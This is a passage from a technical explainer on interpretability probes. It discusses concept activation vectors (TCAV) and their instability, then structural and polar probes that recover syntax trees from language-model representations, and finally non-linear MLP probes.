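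They then calculated TCAV scores for GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The scores also showed that the networks were sensitive to gender and race, although neither was among their labels. For example, the "female" concept was highly relevant to aprons, and one race concept to ping-pong balls. For dumbbells, where the CAVs used the sets of 30 pictures, arms mattered more than the other concepts. This fits an earlier observation that pictures generated to activate a dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the dumbbell.

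Most of these results are expected, but that doesn't prove the method measures what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore set up an experiment in which they could roughly determine the right answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one version of the training set, the caption always named the object. In other versions, they replaced some of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different proportion of wrong captions. A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption or both.

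To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. They also trained one CAV for the object and one for the caption, using pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high whatever the proportion of wrong captions, and so was the TCAV score for the object. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the proportion of wrong captions, and so did the TCAV score for the object.

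This is probably the paper's best evidence that TCAV scores can track what a network uses. The ground truth is only approximate, because a picture without a caption differs from all the training images, and the network's accuracy could fall for that reason alone. The object and the caption were also easy to separate, while concepts in ordinary photographs often are not.

Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge saliency maps from two of these networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only wrong ones. Each person did six tasks about a single network, covering the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified which was more important 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.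 They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

The study's participants saw only saliency maps and could not answer this question from them. The study did not test how well they would have done with TCAV scores.

The last application was to diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade these photographs by looking for particular signs, such as small aneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one.

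The TCAV scores for grade 1 sometimes diverged from the doctors' criteria. One kind of aneurysm had a fairly high score even though it indicates a more severe grade. Kim and colleagues connect this to the network often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1. But a high TCAV score for grade 1 means that moving towards the aneurysm concept raises the network's output for grade 1. This would not by itself make the network choose grade 2, so the TCAV score doesn't fully explain the error.

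### The choice of pictures

Because example pictures define the concept, different pictures can give different CAVs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained CAVs for 32 concepts on a scene-classification network, once with pictures from the dataset ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal. The probes worked well on both datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two CAVs for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

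Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets have different contents. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. Using probe weights as directions may also contribute, since the weights cancel noise that differs between the two datasets. The comparison covers only the vectors. TCAV scores could in principle still agree, but vectors this different give little reason to expect it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept pictures that resemble the network's training data.

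They also object that many of the concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain. It would be odd for a network to recognise bedrooms by first detecting beds if beds were harder to detect than bedrooms. In one of their experiments, an explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". They measured this with linear probes on a different network, trained on ImageNet, so the concepts might be easier to learn from the network under study. A researcher can still check a probe's accuracy before interpreting its CAV, and they argue for dropping concepts that are hard to learn.

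*Concept activation vectors* (2025), an earlier paper by Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, calls the choice of non-concept data "rather arbitrary" and warns that TCAV scores may depend strongly on it. It also considers an adversary who tries to push the scores towards 0 or 1.

In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues ran into the problem with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They trained CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, using 70 pictures per concept. With random pictures of skin lesions as counterexamples, the probes were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, hardly better than guessing. They therefore also used counterexamples that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, and found that this could substantially alter what a CAV meant.

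One way to avoid an arbitrary choice of counterexamples is to use none. Lee and colleagues describe work on classifiers of abusive language that averages the representations of the positive examples alone. This average also includes whatever all inputs have in common, which subtracting the average of the counterexamples would remove. Another approach is to have an algorithm find the concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues cut pictures of one class into segments at several resolutions and group similar segments, so nobody has to collect a concept set. A person still has to look at the groups and decide what they show.

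### Entangled concepts

Even a well-chosen concept set can give a CAV that mixes several concepts. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. They trained one network on pictures where all combinations were equally likely, and another on pictures where every red object was a triangle. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in the second network than in the first. In a third network, trained on pictures where red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

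The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape. In the network trained on all combinations, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the network trained on pictures where all red shapes were triangles, "red" had a high score too. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. They think the network is unlikely to use colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles.

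Their conclusion is plausible but doesn't quite follow. Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle. It could still treat red as additional evidence for a triangle, which would cause no errors if every red shape is a triangle. A researcher cannot tell from the TCAV score alone whether the network uses red or whether the CAV for "red" partly encodes "triangle".

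CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions. Each object in the Elements dataset has only one colour, and the CAV for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green". A high score for red could therefore partly reflect a negative effect of blue. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting their scores.

A CAV can also encode a position. If the stripes in a concept set are always on the left, the CAV may represent stripes on the left. Because Kim and colleagues keep the activations for all grid positions, a researcher can check this by computing the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each position. Nicolson and colleagues used such CAVs to show that a network's sensitivity to stripes depended on where the stripes were. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left had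 a high score, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

### Conflicting layers

TCAV scores for the same concept and class may contradict each other at different layers. In one Elements network, Nicolson and colleagues found that crosses had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the probes at every layer were more than 93 per cent accurate. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but results at earlier layers suggested that these classes were not sensitive to stripes.

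To measure how common this is, they gave each combination of class and concept a score from 0, if the layers were evenly split on the direction of the influence, to 1, if they all agreed. The average across six classes and 16 concepts in ResNet-50 was 0.87. About 2 per cent of the combinations were evenly split, and 14 per cent scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Contradictions are therefore in the minority, but researchers who test only one layer cannot detect them.

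CAVs from different layers are not interchangeable. For two to be equivalent, adding the earlier layer's CAV to its activations would have to cause the same shift at the later layer for every input. This fails if, for example, a coordinate passes through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a value of 2 then changes the output by 1, but adding 1 to a value of −3 changes nothing. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the shift can be the same for every input only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a periodic function whose period is the CAV, which is unlikely in a trained network.

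They speculate that CAVs at different layers represent different components of the same concept. If so, contradictory scores can all be correct, since each measures the effect of a different component. They recommend training CAVs at several layers and reporting them all.

### CAVs that point away from the concept

TCAV moves representations along the probe's weight vector, so it is particularly sensitive to any difference between that vector and the change the concept produces in them.

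In the earlier example with two coordinates, the concept changes only the first one, but the best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1). Suppose the class score depends only on the second coordinate and decreases as that coordinate increases, with gradient (0, −1) for every picture. Adding the concept then leaves the class score unchanged. But the dot product of the gradient and the CAV is positive for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum.

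Pahde and colleagues show the same effect in a two-dimensional simulation. They chose a concept direction that had no effect on the classifier's output and rotated the noise. The sensitivity calculated from a trained probe changed with the angle of the noise, while the sensitivity calculated from the difference of class means stayed at zero. They call the difference of means a pattern-based CAV and propose using it for TCAV instead of a trained probe.

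Pahde and colleagues also tested it on artificial pictures of birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing or beak, and the other parts were random, so a network could recognise the class only by that part. They measured how far the TCAV scores for the defining parts were from the neutral 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance in all three networks, while CAVs from trained probes reached it in ResNet18 but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. This measure ignores direction, however, so a score of 0, which would wrongly suggest that the defining part counts against the class, would look as good as a score of 1.

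CAVs can also help correct networks. Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into some melanoma pictures, and the networks learned to use them as a shortcut. The researchers then trained the networks further, penalising the square of their sensitivity to the timestamp CAV. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a saliency method attributed to the timestamp fell from 62 per cent to 26 per cent with a pattern-based CAV, but only to 54 per cent with the best of the trained probes. In ResNet18, this share barely changed with either method, falling from 30 per cent to 28 or 29 per cent, although accuracy on pictures with timestamps improved most with the pattern-based CAV.

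Pattern-based CAVs do not solve entanglement, and Pahde and colleagues still recommend trained probes for detecting concepts.

FastCAV, a 2025 method, takes the average activation for the concept pictures and subtracts the average for all the pictures, with and without the concept. If a share *c* of the pictures are counterexamples, the result is *c* times the difference between the class means. FastCAV therefore points in the same direction as a pattern-based CAV.

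### Unstable scores and the work of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on how much TCAV scores vary when a researcher repeats the analysis with new random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. In experiments, they found the same pattern for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, as well as for concept activation regions, which allow curved boundaries.

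But the variance of the TCAV scores often stopped falling, or hardly fell. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero. In the example with five zebras, turning *v* by 7 degrees from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.87) changes the sensitivity of zebra 3 from 0.2 to about −0.2, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6. With more random pictures, *v* turns less from run to run, and eventually the sensitivity of zebra 3 keeps the same sign. But if a picture's sensitivity would be exactly zero with unlimited data, even the smallest turn can change its sign.

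Kim and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over many runs, and Wenkmann and Garreau support that approach. They found that TCAV scores were more stable when they split 2,000 random pictures into several sets, trained a CAV on each and averaged the scores. For uses that need the vector itself, such as removing a bias from a network, they recommend taking the difference of means on a single large set, which gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time.

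In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) agree about the cause but dispute the advice to split the pictures. Each smaller set gives a noisier CAV, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a concept has a weak positive effect on one picture, so that the true sensitivity is 0.4 standard errors above zero for a CAV trained on all the data. If the errors are normally distributed, as their model assumes, this CAV gets the sign right 66 per cent of the time. Splitting the data into five sets lowers that to 57 per cent for each CAV. The share of positive signs among the five varies less between repetitions than the single CAV's sign, but its mean is 0.57 rather than 0.66.

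Schnoor and colleagues propose keeping all the data together and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. For each picture, the researcher divides the sensitivity S by its standard error and applies the cumulative normal distribution Φ to the result. A sensitivity of zero then counts as 0.5, one standard error above zero as 0.84, and three standard errors above zero as almost 1. If the researcher had no prior expectation about the effect, this number is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A flatter version of the curve has the same average as the split-and-average method and, if their model holds, no larger variance. They describe splitting and averaging as still the state of the art, so their alternative is not established practice.

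The gradual count reduces the effect of small changes in borderline pictures. If the standard error is 0.2 and S changes from 0.01 to −0.01, a picture's contribution falls from 0.52 to 0.48, instead of from 1 to 0 as in the original method. But the gradual count measures how certain the sign is, so large effects still count no more than moderate ones. If all five zebras had a standard error of 0.2, the new score would be 0.74, even though their average sensitivity is negative.

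## The structural probe: reading syntax trees with a linear map

The probes described so far predict one label from one vector, such as "striped" from the representation of a picture or "noun" from that of a word. A dependency tree does not fit this format because it connects all the words of a sentence. A ten-word sentence has 100 million possible trees, even if we ignore the direction and type of the links. That is far too many for a softmax probe, which would need a separate score for each tree.

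A researcher could instead train a classifier on pairs of words to predict whether the syntax tree links them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested the more specific hypothesis that a linear map can turn a sentence's word vectors into points whose distances match the distances between the words in the tree.

### From trees to distances

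The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The dog that chased the cats barks", "barks" is 3 links from "cats" but only 1 from "dog". As Hewitt explains in the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, apart from the direction and type of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

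Let *h*ᵢ be the vector of word *i* at some layer, with *m* coordinates. The structural probe is a single matrix *B* with *k* rows and *m* columns. Its prediction for the tree distance between words *i* and *j* is the squared length of the transformed difference between their vectors:

*d̂*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Suppose the vectors in "dogs chase cats" are (1, 0, 5) for "dogs", (0, 0, 2) for "chase" and (0, 1, −3) for "cats". The squared distances are 10 between "dogs" and "chase", 26 between "chase" and "cats", and 66 between "dogs" and "cats". The corresponding tree distances are 1, 1 and 2. If *B* drops the third coordinate, the squared distances match the tree distances. The third coordinate may encode something unrelated to syntax, such as the topic of the text.

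In a real network, the useful directions are unknown, so the researcher learns *B* from sentences with annotated trees. She minimises

L(*B*) = Σₛ (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

where *d* is the true tree distance, the first sum runs over the training sentences, and |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*. Without the division by |*s*|², long sentences would dominate, since a sentence of 40 words has 16 times as many pairs as one of 10 words.

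The structural probe uses a linear map *B*, but it isn't a linear classifier like the softmax probe, because a squared length is not a weighted sum of coordinates. Its loss is also not convex in *B*. For example, with a single weight *b* and a target of 1, the loss |1 − *b*²| is 0 at *b* = 1 and *b* = −1, but 1 at *b* = 0. Both solutions give the same distances. More generally, rotating the transformed space changes no distances, so its individual axes have no meaning. Any *B* is therefore equivalent to a rotation of the original space followed by a rescaling of each axis, which is the form Limisiewicz and Mareček used for their orthogonal version of the probe in 2021.

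To get a tree from the predicted distances, the researcher computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. She goes through the pairs of words from nearest to farthest and links each pair unless a path already connects them. If the predictions for "dogs chase cats" are 0.7, 1.3 and 1.9 instead of the true distances 1, 1 and 2, she still gets the right tree, because the two shortest distances are still the ones between the verb and each noun.

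The unlabelled undirected attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that appear in the recovered trees. Because UUAS is a weak measure of the distances between words that are not linked, Hewitt and Manning also report the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes a variant called the perceptron probe, which learns the same kind of matrix but is trained only to make the minimum spanning tree correct, not to match the true distances.

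Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root of the tree, which is usually the main verb. This probe has its own matrix *B* and predicts depth as the squared length of *Bh*ᵢ. Its predictions can give the links a direction, since the deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than unsquared distances but did not establish why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

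After the transformation in the example, "chase" is at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between "dogs" and "cats" is 1 + 1 = 2, which is their tree distance. The plain distance is about 1.41. Plain distances would match the tree only if the three words were on a straight line with "chase" in the middle.

Straight-line distances between words cannot all match their tree distances when a word has three dependents, as "chase" does in "dogs often chase cats". Each dependent would have to be at distance 1 from "chase" and at distance 2 from the other two dependents. In a space with any number of dimensions, two points at distance 1 from "chase" can be 2 apart only if they are on opposite sides of it. "Often" and "cats" would therefore both have to be opposite "dogs", which would put them in the same place even though their tree distance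 is 2.

With squared distances, every tree fits. Put the root at the origin and give each link its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. Each word is then one step of length 1 away from the word it depends on, along the axis of their link. For "dogs often chase small cats", this gives:

| Word | Depends on | Position |
|---|---|---|
| chase | (root) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dogs | chase | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
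| often | chase | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| cats | chase | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| small | cats | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The vectors for "dogs" and "small" differ by (1, 0, −1, −1), which has squared length 3, and the path between the two words has three links. In general, a path of *n* links consists of *n* perpendicular steps of length 1, so the squared distance between its ends is *n*. For the same reason, a word's squared distance from the origin equals its depth.

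Coenen and colleagues also prove that no power below 2 works for every tree, because the required distances become impossible once a word has enough dependents. They note that powers above 2 do work, but know of no simple description of the resulting geometry.

A squared distance is not a distance in the strict sense, because the direct route between two points can be longer than a detour through a third. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from first to last is 4, but the two steps through the middle add up to 2. Hewitt and Manning note that this does not affect the recovered tree, because taking square roots does not change which pairs are closer.

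A network may not need to reserve a separate axis for every link in a sentence. Coenen and colleagues suggest that each word could be a random step away from the word it depends on, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between words four links apart would typically be within about 0.2 of 4.

The trees that Coenen and colleagues found in BERT, a language model from Google, were less regular. At layer 16 of the larger version, the average squared length of a link after the transformation ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the link's type, instead of always being 1. They suspect that these differences carry information that dependency trees lack, but did not test this.

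*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) changes the space instead of the power. It uses a curved space in which the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of words in a tree can grow with depth. This probe predicted links whose lengths were distributed more like those of the true links. As the curvature approaches zero, the probe becomes the ordinary one.

### The original experiment

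Hewitt and Manning tested two sizes of BERT, which learned to fill in missing words from the context on both sides, and ELMo, an older model with recurrent layers. They took their trees from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated articles from the *Wall Street Journal*.

They also used baselines to measure how well a probe could do without a network that had learned syntax. One baseline links each word to the next. Another uses ELMo's initial word vectors, which do not depend on context. A third passes these vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, as large as ELMo's.

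| Source of the tree | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo, word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Same vectors after an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
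| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

Linking each word to the next recovers almost half of the correct links, because many English words depend on a neighbouring word. A UUAS of 50 per cent is therefore no evidence of syntax. The untrained layer did better than this baseline, but its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. The fairest comparison is between the untrained layer and ELMo's trained layer of the same size, where training added about 17 percentage points. Without an untrained BERT for comparison, it is less clear how much of BERT's score comes from training.

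Hewitt and Manning conclude that the models' vector geometry implicitly contains entire syntax trees, but this is only approximately true. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, and at a UUAS of 82.5 per cent the probe gets about three of them wrong on average. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a more complex probe would almost certainly recover more links, but it would test a weaker claim about how the network arranges the information.

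They then limited *k*, the number of rows in the matrix and thus of dimensions in the transformed space. For all three models, the probe did not improve once *k* exceeded 64 or 128, although the original vectors had 768 or 1,024 dimensions. The probe thus needs only a small part of the space for syntax, which leaves most of it for other information.

UUAS also depends heavily on the data. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, trained linear probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT as a baseline for a kernelised version. UUAS was 58.0 per cent for English and ranged across languages from 48.5 per cent for Tamil to 68.6 per cent for Korean. They used a different treebank, at most 12,000 sentences per language and a different version of BERT, so the gap between their English score and the 80 per cent above has no single explanation.

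The probe's results also depend on the annotation scheme. Linguists disagree, for example, about whether a preposition depends on its noun or the noun on the preposition. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison of two schemes in which ELMo and BERT matched Universal Dependencies better than the alternative in most languages. It also describes an experiment with multilingual BERT in which a single matrix could reconstruct tree distances in 11 languages. This suggests that the model represents the syntax of these languages in a shared part of its representation space.

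### Adding the direction and type of links

The structural probe cannot distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat". In both sentences, the two nouns are one link from the verb and two links from each other. The depth probe can show that both nouns depend on the verb, but not which one is the subject.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the direction of *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) as well as its length. In the "dogs chase cats" example, the subject is one step from the verb along the first axis, and the object is one step along the second. If subjects and objects followed this pattern in every sentence, the direction of a link would reveal its type.

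Their *polar probe* adds a second term to the loss. For two true links with difference vectors *s* and *s*′, always taken in the same order of head and dependent, the term is

(cos(*Bs*, *Bs*′) − *t*)²

where cos is the cosine similarity, and *t* is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they do not. Links of the same type should therefore be parallel, and links of different types perpendicular. The full loss is the structural probe's loss plus λ times the average of this term, with λ = 10 in their experiments.

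After training, the researcher averages the transformed difference vectors for each type of link to get a prototype. To classify a new link, she picks the type whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine similarity to the link's transformed difference vector. She uses the sign of that similarity to determine which word depends on the other, because swapping the two words reverses the difference vector.

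The two parts of the loss can conflict. In "big red car", both adjectives depend on "car" through the same type of link. If both are exactly one step from "car" in the same direction, they end up at the same point, although their tree distance is 2. The minimum spanning tree would then link them to each other and miss one of the true links. So no polar probe can satisfy both requirements exactly for every sentence. The conflict seems to do little harm in practice, since the polar probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe in Meta's language model Llama-2-7B.

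Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probes on the English Web Treebank, a collection of annotated blogs, emails, reviews and other online texts. They first tested how well the directions of two links predicted whether the links had the same type. The AUROC was 0.95 for the polar probe and 0.74 for the structural probe. It was 0.80 without a probe, perhaps because the original vectors already cluster by part of speech, and 0.50 for a polar probe on an untrained language model.

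They counted how many links the polar probe recovered with the right direction and type. At layer 16, the score was 70.2 per cent for BERT-large, 62.9 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 per cent for Mistral-7B. The probe worked best on Llama with 128 dimensions, a number similar to the structural probe's.

BERT-large has the highest score even though it has about a twentieth as many parameters as the other two. A likely reason is that Llama and Mistral process text from left to right. They compute the vector for "dogs" before they reach "chase", so this vector cannot encode that "dogs" is the subject of "chase". BERT's vector for "dogs" can reflect the whole sentence. Llama may represent the link only in the vector for the later word, so its lower score does not mean that it is worse at syntax.

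### Results on newer language models

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses the structural probe to compare the predicted distance between a chosen pair of words across different versions of a sentence. It fits a separate 64-row matrix for each layer of a language model, using the English Web Treebank.

Researchers also use the structural probe to track changes within a model. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) added information from syntax trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and compared the UUAS of each layer before and after. The scores rose mainly in the lower and upper layers. Keeping the treebank and the probe's settings fixed makes such a comparison more informative than one between studies.

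An average UUAS can hide large differences between types of links. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, calculated UUAS separately for each type in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probe did best on links that involve a small, fixed set of words, such as the "was" in "was eaten". It did better on links between a verb and its object than on those between a verb and its subject. It did worst on links to adverbial clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

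Frequency does not explain the pattern, because adverbial clauses are about as common in the treebank as the "was eaten" type of link. Vigneaux and colleagues found that two other factors accounted for most of the variation. One was the number of words between the linked words. Recovery fell steeply over the first few words and then levelled off. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) had reported a consistent overall decline.

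The other factor was how much the words at the upper end of the link, which other words depend on, varied. The probe recovered fewer links of a type if these words had very different vectors. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that the attention mechanism then has more trouble finding the right word. They did not find the same patterns in a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, so information about which words tend to occur together is not enough to produce them.

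A short link is not always easy to recover. In Coenen and colleagues' measurements, adverbial clauses had some of the shortest links after the transformation, and the "was eaten" type had some of the longest. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, so the comparison is rough. But the mismatch makes sense geometrically, because a minimum spanning tree leaves out a short link if even shorter links connect the same two words through other words.

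Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, applied the polar probe to relations that a text describes, such as family ties or the positions of objects. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences like "Amelia is the mother of James" in random order, followed by a question that listed all the names. The probe used only the vectors of the names in that list, because the descriptions tend to mention related people close together and the probe could have relied on that.

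In the middle layers, predicted and true distances had a rank correlation of about 0.80, and the correlation for the type of relation was about 0.50 to 0.70. Both were close to zero in an untrained network. This probe's loss depended only on the order of the distances, so squaring them would not have changed it. The scores fell as the descriptions became more complex. For metro maps and for interactions such as who helps whom, adding two more stops or people cut the score for the type of relation by more than half.

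## Non-linear probes

A linear probe can miss information that a representation contains. Suppose one coordinate of a sentence's representation is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and another coordinate does the same for the verb. The probe must predict whether the subject and verb disagree, as in "the dogs barks". This label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two coordinates, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

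A linear probe with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and constant *b* would have to satisfy four conditions:

*w*₁ + *b* > 0, *w*₂ + *b* > 0, *b* < 0, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and adding the last two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0, so no such probe exists. The best flat boundary gets three of the four cases right. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression does worse, because its best solution sets both weights to zero. A probe that uses the difference of class means also fails, because both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5).

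A multilayer perceptron (MLP) solves the problem with one hidden layer, a set of intermediate numbers between the representation and the output. Two hidden units are enough:

*u*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *u*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

| Subject plural, *x*₁ | Verb plural, *x*₂ | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₁ − 2*u*₂ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
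| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes *W*₂σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂, where σ is a non-linear function applied to each number separately. With 1,024 input coordinates and 8 labels, a linear probe has 8,200 parameters and an MLP with 200 hidden units has 206,608. The extra parameters make it easier for the probe to memorise its training examples. Training is also no longer a convex problem, so two runs can produce different probes.

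The researcher could instead give a linear probe the product of the two coordinates as an extra input, since *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals their XOR. This makes it a polynomial probe. The drawback is the number of products, which is 524,800 for 1,024 coordinates, including squares.

### MLP probes for sentences and word pairs

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, used MLP probes to study encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. They built ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each, partly to train probes with many parameters in case an encoder stored a property non-linearly. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's phrase-structure tree, which groups words into nested phrases. The depths ranged from 5 to 12, and they chose the sentences so that a probe could not infer depth from sentence length.

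Their MLPs had 50, 100 or 200 hidden units, depending on which number worked best on the validation set. They also trained logistic regression on the same vectors. For a recurrent encoder trained to translate English into French, the accuracies were:

| Task | Logistic regression | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the tree | 45.7% | 51.7% |
| Were two clauses swapped? | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| Did another word replace a noun or verb? | 69.9% | 73.2% |
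| Is the object singular or plural? | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 88.1% | 90.3% |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| Sentence length | 79.3% | 80.1% |

Conneau and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can extract most of these properties. They note that the three tasks with gains above 3 percentage points arguably need the most subtle linguistic knowledge. Logistic regression was consistently better than the MLP at identifying which of 1,000 possible words a sentence contained.

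An MLP can predict tree depth better than a linear probe even from vectors that don't store the tree. Conneau and colleagues also probed plain averages of word vectors, which contain no information about word order. The MLP raised accuracy on tree depth from 32.3 to 37.1 per cent, a gain almost as large as with the encoder's vectors. It must have combined information about which kinds of words the sentence contains. The MLP on the encoder's vectors may have done much the same, so its gain doesn't show that the encoder stores tree depth partly in a non-linear form.

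Non-linearity matters for a different reason when a probe classifies pairs of words. A linear probe that receives the two words' vectors side by side adds a weighted sum of the first vector to a weighted sum of the second, so it cannot detect whether the words match, for instance whether "Obama" and "the former president" refer to the same person. Detecting a match requires an interaction between the vectors, as in the XOR example, even if each vector encodes its own word's properties linearly. The structural probe from the previous section includes this interaction because its squared distance, ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖², contains products of the two words' coordinates.

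Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, designed one MLP probe for eight kinds of linguistic label, from parts of speech to whether two phrases refer to the same thing. They call the method edge probing. The probe receives the vectors of one or two spans, which are stretches of consecutive words, and works as follows:

1. A linear map reduces each word's vector to 256 numbers. If there are two spans, each has its own map.
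2. The probe computes a score for each word in a span, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. This is a simple form of attention, so the probe can learn which words of a phrase matter.
3. An MLP receives the resulting vector, or both vectors joined together, and outputs a separate probability for each label.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the network that produced them. A probe that also receives the neighbouring words can evidently learn much of the syntax itself. When Tenney and colleagues used word vectors without context and added two neighbours on each side to the probe's input, it closed 79 per cent of the gap to the full ELMo model.

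With BERT-large, the probe reached an F1 score of 95.4 for naming the type of a dependency link, compared with 80.2 for BERT's initial, context-free word vectors. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the probe finds. The task is easier than the structural probe's because the researchers tell the probe which two words the link joins. They report no linear version of the probe, so the scores do not show how much the hidden layer contributes.

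### A kernel for the structural probe

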